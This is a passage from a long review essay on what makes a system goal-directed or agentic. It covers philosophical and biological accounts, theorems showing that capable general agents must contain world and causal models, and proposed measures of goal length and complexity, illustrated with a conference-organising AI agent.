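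Dennett also explains why engineers can't just keep adding rules. Adding ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more behaviour to control, tends to increase a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Suppose the conference agent faced only one of twenty kinds of event each day. Over 180 days there would be 20¹⁸⁰ possible histories, a number with 235 digits, so no table could list a response to each. Yet anyone who knows the agent is trying to hold a conference in June can predict that it will look for another hotel if the first one closes.

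Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that a goal can unite behaviours that have little else in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and a physiological explanation is unlikely to cover exactly those behaviours. A simple thermostat lacks this variety, because a single mechanism explains every time it switches the heating on.

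This works best as an argument about variety. A long goal matters mainly because more can happen on the way to it. A clock may keep time for a century, but people can still predict it from its design. The environment can be closed as long as it has a great many possible states, whether or not anyone could describe them in advance. Chess has fixed rules and sixty-four squares, yet the only practical way to predict a strong chess program is to assume that it wants to win.

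Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a fact about the system. This addresses a deeper worry, that the value of a goal explanation depends on who needs one. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it, and a sufficiently clever engineer might not need to attribute them to us either. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle. They could foresee every movement of a broker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

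That is a good answer to the objection that agency exists only in the observer's interpretation. It doesn't explain what inside the system produces the pattern, and Dennett warns against assuming that the brain must contain a structure that mirrors the beliefs people attribute to it. More recent mathematical work addresses that question.

### Getting back on course

In another tradition, goals are identified from patterns of behaviour, without reference to beliefs. This approach became prominent in the 1940s, when engineers were building heat-seeking missiles and other self-correcting machines. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the mark of goal-directed behaviour in 1953, and Ernest Nagel later combined it with persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines both. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from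 different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on the way to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome without this compensation.

A falcon shows both properties. It can head for its prey from anywhere in a field, and it changes course if the prey moves. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) describes a homing torpedo that also shows both. The noise of a passing pod of whales draws it off course, but it turns back towards its target ship once the noise has gone. The biologist E. S. Russell had already noted, in a text reproduced in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, that the end state varies less than the method of reaching it.

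Difficult surroundings can help distinguish an agent pursuing a goal from one following a script. If everything goes to plan, the conference agent's behaviour fits many descriptions. It might be working towards a successful conference, or it might be running a script with the line "book the hotel by the station". If that hotel closes, an agent working towards a successful conference should look for another, while one running the script would still try to book it. If the agent also copes with a speaker's illness and a budget cut, that rules out scripts that don't allow for those events.

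However, a disturbance can reveal a disposition without creating it. A thermostat in a sealed cellar is just as good a thermostat as the same model in a draughty hall. Open environments are therefore better places to *test* for goal-directedness. The words "within a certain range" in Tugby's definition allow for degrees of goal-directedness itself. A system that compensates for a wider range of disturbances is more persistent, and the conference agent can correct for closed hotels and late replies, while the thermostat can correct only for temperature. Animals constantly rely on this ability. According to *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), they can weave webs and build dams repeatedly only because they keep adjusting to disturbances that observers rarely notice.

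Lee and McShea turned both properties into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to its goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that never takes a wrong step scores 1. Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the extra distance the system travels for each extra unit of distance between its starting point and the goal. A system that always goes straight to its goal has S = 1 and so scores 1 here too.

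They tried these measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient in a narrow channel, and on a person using one fingertip to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person did this 40 times, with the source in different places. At a distance of three to four grid units, for example, 85 of the person's 120 moves (71%) were towards the source, compared with 44% by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.48.

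| Measure | Bacteria following a chemical | Person following heat |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.09 to 0.48 at distances up to 12 units |
| Plasticity | 0.50 and 0.71, for two different goal lines | 0.18 |

The bacteria scored much higher than the person on plasticity, but Lee and McShea give this little weight because the set-ups were so different. The plasticity figure for bacteria covers only those that reached the goal line, while the person could feel the heat only from about 10 centimetres away and had to search blindly until then. On a plate that spread the heat further, the same person would presumably have scored higher. So these scores can't rank systems tested in different surroundings unless the surroundings are graded too, which supports frameworks that treat environment complexity as a separate dimension. Lee and McShea do conclude more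 generally that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components that are partly independent.

The oldest objection to using persistence and plasticity as criteria for goal-directedness is that too many things have them. A marble in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom after a push and can get there from anywhere on the side. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) recounts how Nagel added a further, rather obscure requirement to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha also questions how Nagel and his contemporaries tested their definitions. They assumed they already knew which things were goal-directed and checked their definitions against those judgments, so they excluded the marble because it seemed to them that it should be excluded.

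McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, treats thermostats, torpedoes, growing embryos and evolution as organised in the same way. In each case, something moves within a larger structure, which he calls a field, that directs it. For a bacterium the field is a chemical gradient, and for a person feeling for a light switch in a dark room it is the wall. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which uses the same theory, holds that goal-directedness doesn't require intention.

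Field theory suggests another reason why hard surroundings might matter. On a smooth gradient, much of a system's direction comes from its surroundings. The marble is the extreme case, since all of its direction comes from the bowl. The conference agent has no gradient to follow, because it gets no signal after each email about whether the conference has become more likely. If it stays on course anyway, more of the direction must come from its own workings.

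Long-term goals also create what Tugby calls the problem of failure. Observers recognise persistence and plasticity by watching a system succeed repeatedly, but some systems pursue goals that they rarely or never reach. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its posture fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared might identify its goal, but Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions based on such questions either have counterexamples or become empty.

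This is a more pressing practical problem for AI systems. Researchers can hide a heat source in 40 different places, but they can't easily run a six-month conference 40 times with a different problem each time. Longer goals leave fewer completed attempts to learn from, so there is the least behavioural evidence about the systems that the criterion ranks highest.

### What cognition is for

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith defended the environmental complexity thesis, the view that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. He used "complexity" to mean variety, or how many different states the surroundings can be in. An organism in a uniform world can always do the same thing, so it would waste resources on machinery that tells one state from another.

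A simple calculation shows when such machinery pays. Suppose the world is in its usual state with probability p, which is at least one half, and otherwise in one other state. The right action for the current state is worth 1 and the wrong action is worth 0. An organism that always acts as if the world were in its usual state gets p on average. A flexible organism senses the state correctly with probability r and pays a cost c for its sense organs and brain, so it gets r − c. Flexibility is worthwhile only if

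r − c > p

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the flexible organism gets 0.85. It does much better than the rigid one if the two states are equally common, but worse if the usual state occurs 95% of the time. If r = 0.5, its senses are no better than a coin toss, and it never does better than the rigid organism, however variable the world is.

The coin-toss case matters for a criterion that mentions "unpredictable" environments, because thinking doesn't help anyone deal with some unpredictable events, such as lottery draws. Thinking helps in an unpredictable environment when the agent can find out what has happened in time to respond. For example, the conference agent couldn't have known that the hotel would close, but it can read the email announcing the closure.

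Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make a similar case for flexibility. Wired-in behaviour needs less cognition and can serve an agent well in recurring circumstances, but it makes the agent less able to adapt to new ones. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton rate the larva as an agent with a low profile, much like a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Agents with higher profiles evolved later and could solve a wider range of problems in a wider range of environments. However, Chai and Railton grade seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, instead of using a single scale, and they expect different agents to be strong in different capacities.

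Even if cognition exists to deal with complexity, something can survive in a complex environment without much cognition. Bacteria thrive in soil, seawater and intestines, partly by multiplying fast enough to absorb heavy losses. People often simplify their surroundings instead of dealing with the complexity, as when a factory owner keeps the lighting constant and sorts the parts before they reach the robot. AI systems also did not evolve in the environments where they work. A developer can use a powerful language model just to sort messages into two folders, and we can't tell from that simple job how the model would manage elsewhere. Godfrey-Smith's thesis is therefore a much better reason to judge a system by the environments it *can* handle than by the one it is in.

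### The size of a goal

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposed comparing agents as different as a cell, a dog and a robot by the size of their goals. He called the region of space and time that a system's goals can concern its "cognitive light cone", after the light cone in physics, which contains everything that could have affected an event and everything the event could affect. A bacterium's goals extend to the sugar concentration immediately around it over a short time. A dog's goals cover its neighbourhood and the near future. A person can work for a result on another continent, or for one that will come only after their death.

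Levin also applies the idea to the parts of an animal. Cells in a tissue work together on tasks much larger than any one cell, such as rebuilding an organ in the right shape. He interprets cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which a cell that loses electrical communication with its neighbours reverts to the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its environment.

The light cone matches the criterion's emphasis on long goals more closely than the other ideas do, but it is a weaker argument for the criterion. Someone who doubts that bigger goals mean more agency will see the light cone as a vivid restatement of that claim. The account of cancer is more persuasive because it ties the size of a goal to something biologists can study in the laboratory.

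A machine's goals can be much smaller than its reach. A weather satellite observes half the planet for years without pursuing any goal on that scale. The size of a goal also differs from its complexity. AlphaGo's goal covers one board and a few hours, so its light cone is tiny, but the goal is very hard to achieve. A timer that waters a row of trees every week for thirty years serves a much longer goal with almost no structure. The timer's light cone would be large if drawn from its purpose, but would barely extend beyond the next watering if drawn from what the timer keeps track of.

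### The bacterium and the tool

Some researchers object that none of these comparisons first establishes that the system being graded is an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions that an agent must meet. It must define itself as an individual, so that the boundary between it and its surroundings doesn't depend on an observer. It must be an active source of its interaction with its environment. And it must regulate that activity by its own norms, so that success and failure mean something for the system itself.

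The second condition doesn't require a system to supply the energy for what it does. A bird that glides lets the wind carry it and makes only small adjustments. A diver in mid-air moves almost exactly like someone who has fallen off a cliff, but the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues use a series of cases to show that no condition is enough without the others:

| Case | Defines itself as an individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agency? |
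|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person during a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium passes because its metabolism continually rebuilds the cell, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must find nutrients or fall apart, so there is something it ought to do for its own sake. A robot usually counts as one thing only because its parts are bolted together and its designer finds the whole useful. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to optimise.

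By this standard, the conference agent is not an agent. The user chose its goal, and the software is unaffected if the conference collapses. Giving it six years instead of six months, or access to the whole internet instead of one inbox, would not make it one. This also challenges Dennett, who sees only differences of degree between a thermostat and a person, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues see a difference in kind between a thermostat and a bacterium.

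The usual reply is that the two sides are answering different questions, since a threshold determines whether something is an agent and a scale determines how much it can do as one. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make the distinction precise for AI. They separate autonomy in means, the freedom to work out how to reach a given goal, from the stronger condition of autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. Their "functional agency" requires only autonomy in means. A system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They treat all three abilities as matters of degree, and exclude the thermostat because it heats and cools by the same fixed thresholds whatever happens.

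Barandiaran and colleagues accept part of this reply. They call their definition minimal and write that agency grows more complex mainly through space and time, which sounds much like Levin's view. A bacterium climbing a chemical gradient registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling, not that it is moving through space. Honeybees may find their way home by restoring an ordered sequence of remembered views. People can think about places and dates in the abstract. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise places purposeful systems on a line from the first protocells to humans.

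The reply removes the apparent contradiction, because a bacterium can be a complete agent with very small goals, while the conference agent can handle large goals without being an agent in that sense. But it doesn't show that the scale measures agency below the threshold. Barandiaran and colleagues describe growth in the world as it appears from the agent's own perspective, and a tool has no such perspective. They could agree that the conference agent ranks far above the travel chatbot and still insist that both are tools. Calling the conference agent "more agentic" is then a choice of words, which is harmless as long as nobody infers that the system has interests of its own.

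The threshold also has weak points. People often act on goals that somebody else set, and an employee who organises a conference on a manager's orders is surely acting as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that people internalise social norms and that success or failure then has some effect on them, which is true of the employee but not of the software. They have more trouble saying exactly what makes a system the active source of an interaction. They concede that the modeller often decides whether the system is adjusting its relationship with the environment or the two are merely affecting each other. Their definition was meant to work without an observer, but this gives the observer a role, much as Abel and colleagues would expect.

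The threshold doesn't permanently exclude machines either. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggest that self-sustaining habits or patterns of neural activity could play the role that metabolism plays in a cell. Even if a program only sold raffle tickets, it would come closer to their conditions than the conference agent does if it had to earn the money for its own computing and broke down permanently when the money ran out.

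## What must a system know to reach long goals in a changing environment?

If an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal, the system presumably has some grasp of how its surroundings respond to it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it needs an internal model of those surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that many people read as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the "model" in that theorem can be trivial, because even a controller that takes the same action in every state can qualify. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without an internal model of the world.

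Theorems published since 2024 settle part of this dispute. Under certain assumptions, a system that reliably reaches many different long goals must have learned how its actions change its surroundings. If it also copes with enough changes in them, it must have learned what causes what. These results support the criterion in a way the philosophical arguments don't, because they tie both long goals and changing environments to something the system has learned.

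### Sub-goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues study environments with a finite number of states and actions. For every state s, action a and possible next state s′, there is a fixed probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. The agent always sees which state it is in, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error. Other researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, as Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

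The simplest goal is to bring about a particular state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal consists of several such sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one. By contrast, measurements of real AI systems usually express a task's length as the time a person would need for it.

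Their example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine, through a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Suppose the repair takes ten steps, each step works 95% of the time, and the robot has time for only one of the two options. The repair then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the robot should look for the engineer if that works 70% of the time. If it acted as though each step worked 97% of the time, it would overestimate the repair's chance of success at 74% and choose wrongly. With a one-step repair, the same two-point error would not change its choice.

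The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot could fix the machine or alert an engineer 70% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 63% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent stays within δ on every goal up to depth n, but they assume nothing about how it was built or trained.

### What long goals require

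Given such an agent, an outsider who knows only which actions it chooses for which goals can estimate every probability in the environment. The error of each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a result follows an action half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent has δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1001. The probability estimated from the agent's choices could therefore be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74 at depth 11, but must be between about 0.48 and 0.52 at depth 1001. Halving the error requires goals about four times as deep.

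Greater goal depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it meets that standard for goals up to depth 1001, the largest possible error is about 0.07. The theorem therefore guarantees more knowledge in this agent than in one that nearly matches the best possible agent but only up to depth 11.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P. An agent can satisfy the theorem while acting as if such an event never happened. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the conference agent must have learned how often hotels close unexpectedly, even if it is very good at long goals.

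### How a choice reveals a probability

In the proof, the agent has to choose one side of a bet. Suppose a certain supplier answers an email the same day with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to learn this probability from the agent's behaviour. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can start with action a and then get at most k same-day answers from ten emails, or start with action b and then get more than k. The first action commits the agent to one of these outcomes, so it shows the researcher which one the agent treats as more likely.

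The researcher repeats the question with increasing values of k. At k = 2, the best choice is "more than 2", which succeeds 62% of the time. At k = 3, it is "at most 3", which succeeds 65% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches sides at 3, and dividing 3 by the ten emails gives the right answer, 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 has more room for error and could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the researcher's estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

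Each email adds two sub-goals, one for sending it in the right circumstances and one for the result, and the opening action adds one more, so a goal with ten emails has depth 21. Longer series give more precise estimates because the share of attempts that succeed varies less. The researcher can ask about every state, action and result, and so reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

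This is why Richens and colleagues describe learning to reach such goals as equivalent, in terms of information, to learning a world model. To estimate one probability, the proof uses only about as many goals as there are attempts in the series, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal.

### Immediate goals and single goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. If every action in an environment has the same effect, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an outsider can't learn anything about them from the agent's choices. The same reasoning applies to the text classifier, which has to pick the more likely label but never has to build on the result.

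This is a reason to treat the step from immediate goals to longer ones as important, as most of the frameworks do. But a long goal alone doesn't require a model of the environment. The thirty-year watering timer needs no model of the trees, because it has only one task. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies agents that are optimal for one fixed objective, and treats them as holding only part of the information about their environment. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires goals to be varied as well as long, so it does not fit neatly under goal complexity in frameworks that count variety separately as generality.

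### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could have at most five different results in a given state. They trained agents on records of random wandering that were between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then used a simplified version of the betting method to estimate the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors were:

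| Greatest depth used in the questions | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the bound predicts. Deeper questions alone helped much less. For agents with 500 steps of training, going from depth 10 to depth 600 barely reduced the error, presumably because their model of the environment was poor and deeper questions couldn't improve it.

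All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The method worked anyway, which suggested that good average performance might be enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved that it is, when the average is taken over a suitable set of test goals.

The experiment is weaker evidence on the original dispute, because these agents were designed to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The researchers recovered a model from the agents' behaviour alone, without access to the one inside, but this doesn't show that an agent built without a model would develop one.

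### Adapting to changed surroundings

The probabilities in these environments never change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had already studied what an agent must learn if its environment changes. They describe an environment as a network of variables, some of which influence others. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its score depends on the decision and the variables. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. It can therefore be used to predict what will happen if somebody interferes with one of them. A record of how the variables usually vary together isn't always enough to predict this.

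In the paper's example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a new ward, where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

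Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general. Suppose an agent always makes the best decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment, such as fixing a variable at one value or shifting it by a constant amount. An outsider can then use the agent's decisions to work out the entire causal network that leads to its score, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the outsider gets an approximate network, which may lack some of the weaker links. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely the score varies but not its average.

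Once again, the proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that after change A, the first of two decisions is better by x points, and after change B, the second is better by y points. The researcher tells the agent that A will happen with probability q and B otherwise. The first decision is better on average if

qx > (1 − q)y

If the agent switches at q = 0.25, then x must be three times y. Many such comparisons are enough to determine the network. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives a more intuitive explanation. To control an outcome despite interference, an agent must account for whatever directly influences the outcome, then whatever influences those things, and so on back through the network.

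Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision affects its score only directly, not by changing other variables that determine the score. This assumption holds for a doctor who only classifies patients, but not for the conference agent, whose emails change what the suppliers do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms its products.

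### New environments require more knowledge than new goals

Suppose the conference agent notices that visits to the conference website and new registrations rise and fall together each day. Visits might lead to registrations, or people might register by email and then visit the website to read the programme. As long as nothing interferes with this pattern, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which explanation is right. It only needs to know how likely each combination of visits and registrations is, given the previous day's figures and its own actions.

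Now the user announces that the website will be offline on Monday. If visits lead to registrations, the agent should expect fewer registrations and perhaps extend the deadline. If registrations lead to visits, it doesn't need to do anything. Two agents could therefore be equally good at every goal in the old environment, but only one might know what to do in the new one.

Richens and colleagues use a more abstract version of this case to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. The probabilities that suffice for new goals don't determine which of two variables influences the other at the same moment. By contrast, Richens and Everitt show that a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the environment's variables.

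An agent that reaches many long goals must know the effects of its own actions, so it too has some causal knowledge. The comparison assumes that one agent can handle the full range of goals and the other the full range of changes. An agent that copes with two or three familiar disruptions may know far less than one that reaches thousands of different goals in a stable environment.

The criterion makes two separate demands, and a score that combines them can be misleading. For example, under Shavit and colleagues' definition of environmental complexity, an agent could raise its score by working longer in surroundings that never change, without learning anything about what would happen if they did.

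### When nobody announces the change

Richens and Everitt study agents that are told what has changed. They point out that this makes the task easier, so an agent that has to notice changes for itself needs at least as much knowledge. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) show in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that such an agent also needs a suitable memory.

Two hotels may have identical booking pages, even though one honours its reservations and the other has begun to cancel them without warning. An agent should book only the first, but it can't tell from the page which one it is dealing with. It has to remember something from earlier, such as another customer's complaint. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different information in memory in each when it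 reaches that situation.

Their theorem applies only if the wrong action hurts performance enough and any nearly optimal agent is likely enough to reach the situation. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent has a world model, since the agent may remember only that something is wrong with the hotel. Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions about the memory to show that one could reconstruct the effects of actions from it. Still, the result supports Bent's requirement that agents keep track of state between interactions, at least in environments that can change without notice.

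### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that always respond the same way to the same history and goal, and can see the whole state of their environment. Language models often choose partly at random, and the conference agent can't see a supplier's finances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

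Randomised agents must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise, an agent could flip a coin for every bet and still meet the standard, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, as these figures for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 show:

| Goal depth | Largest error, agent that never randomises | Largest error, agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
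| 1001 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

At depth 11, the bound for randomised agents is useless, because guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 1001, the two bounds are close. Randomness therefore lets an agent reach short goals with less knowledge, but makes little difference on very long ones.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that don't randomise. Some of the original goals have a huge number of alternatives, because successes and failures can come in any order. Goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "three successes in a row or ten failures in a row", and the error can shrink faster as the goals get deeper.

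The result for hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent only has to get its first action right. It can then wander at random until it happens to reach the right state often enough, and it can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly.

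An agent doesn't always need to know about hidden states when its goals refer only to what it observes. If every state looks the same, for example, the agent can satisfy every such goal without knowing anything about the hidden states. Nayebi works with predictions about observations and concludes that one can't generally recover the hidden probabilities from an agent's behaviour, because different hidden environments can produce the same observations. But an agent that does well must still remember whatever it needs to predict what it will observe.

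How users judge the conference agent determines which conclusion applies to it. If they care whether the hotel has reserved the rooms, their goals refer to the true state of the world. If they only check for a confirmation message, an agent can satisfy them without knowing how often such messages are wrong.

### From finite environments to open ones

An agent can't easily keep the same failure rate as its goals get longer. Suppose it does 1% worse than the best possible agent on each sub-goal. After 100 sub-goals, it succeeds only 37% as often as the best agent, and after 1,000, less than 0.01% as often. To stay within δ = 0.1 at depth 1001, it could lose only about one part in 10,000 per sub-goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that choose their actions from the current state and the goal alone. Unless such an agent is perfect,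 its failure rate will exceed any limit below 1 at some depth. The original bound's most impressive figures therefore describe agents that are very nearly perfect.

Real agents are better at some things than others, so Lu and colleagues test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. This suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting a payment form, because an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of everything else. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly shows that agents that perform well on deep tasks over a limited set of actions need only a partial world model covering those actions.

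The deep goals in the proofs are also unlike most goals that people care about. A goal of depth 1001 consists of trying the same step 500 times, after betting on the number of successes. Organising a conference might also involve 500 steps, but nearly all of them would be different, and many would be irreversible. An agent might be excellent at organising conferences without learning to bet well on repeated trials, and we could then conclude nothing about it from the theorem. Richens and colleagues suspect that other sets of goals would also force an agent to learn a world model, but leave finding them to future work.

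Open environments violate the assumptions more seriously. Nobody can list their states in advance, and their probabilities change as suppliers go bankrupt and new ones appear. Richens and Everitt allow only for changes to a fixed set of variables, so their theorem would not cover a kind of event left out of that set either. None of these theorems establishes what success in an open environment requires.

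Richens and colleagues conclude that if nobody can learn in advance how an environment works, no agent can be guaranteed to reach long goals in it, and any agent will have to learn as it acts. Its progress then depends on how quickly it can try things and see the results. For example, the conference agent can't find out how a venue handles cancellations until the venue answers its emails.

### Having a world model and using it

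None of this shows that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but many kinds of machinery could produce that behaviour. In a small environment, a table listing the right action for every history and goal would pass the test, although it only looks up answers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the causal theorem likewise doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the causal model internally. Brooks could therefore accept both theorems and still maintain that a machine needs no separate internal map, provided its reactions carry the same information.

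Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the position was unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board, though only to predict legal moves, not to plan how to win.

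## How is the length and complexity of a goal measured?

Goal depth is easy to count in a theorem because the researcher writes out the sub-goals. An agent organising a conference has no such list, and two organisers might divide the same conference into 30 parts or 300. Researchers have proposed several other measures. Most of the data comes from one of them, the time horizon, which measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

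### Steps and layers

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the number of steps in a plan as a rough measure of goal complexity, but counting actions leaves out the difficulty of deciding what to do. In one of their own examples, choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is far more complex than switching off a light. Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the rate, since a central bank carries out its choice by announcing one number.

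Counting operations can also make a task look longer than it is when the agent is inefficient. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of a particular run, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Lassiter and Bent describe a score from robot navigation that corrects for this. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that completed the twenty-operation task in eighty operations would score 0.25. The score can be calculated only if the shortest route is known, and for a task such as organizing a conference by email, nobody knows the smallest number of emails needed.

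Steps also differ in importance. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes that changed only two things in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

Complexity can also be measured by counting layers. Planning researchers often divide a goal into a strategic level (hold the conference), a tactical level (find a venue, settle the programme) and an operational level (send this email). This distinguishes the conference from a list of 500 unrelated errands, which has many steps but almost no structure. However, a planner can add a layer by grouping some tasks under a new heading, so the count depends as much on the plan as on the goal.

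### Objectives and constraints

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count competing objectives and constraints towards complexity. Competing objectives make a goal harder if the agent has to trade one against another. But if the cheapest venue is also the closest to the station, adding "close to the station" to the goal of finding the cheapest venue doesn't make it harder.

The number of constraints is an even less reliable measure. A budget of €8 million for 200 chemists would hardly affect the conference agent's choices. A budget of €80,000 forces it to compare venues, catering and travel grants. With €800, the agent can see within minutes that the goal is impossible. Each budget counts as one constraint, but the €80,000 budget requires the most work. Some constraints make a task easier, such as requiring the conference to be in Lyon, which saves the agent from searching the rest of Europe.

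### Descriptions and computing resources

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list more formal measures. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. "Win this game of Go" has a short description, even with the rules included. "Print 200 badges with these 200 random codes" has a long one because random codes can't be compressed, although an ordinary office printer can do the task. The measure therefore reflects how much a user has to specify. It is also limited in practice because no program can compute it for every case.

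Shannon entropy, the second measure, gives the unpredictability of a goal in bits. If a library robot must fetch one of eight equally likely books, the request has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This figure doesn't depend on how far away the books are, so it is the same whether they are on the next shelf or in eight different countries.

The third measure is the computing time and memory needed to reach the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link their levels of goal complexity to standard classes of computational problem. The minimal level, GC.1, corresponds to P, the problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly even as they grow. GC.3 and GC.4 correspond to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. GC.5 corresponds to problems that no program can solve in general.

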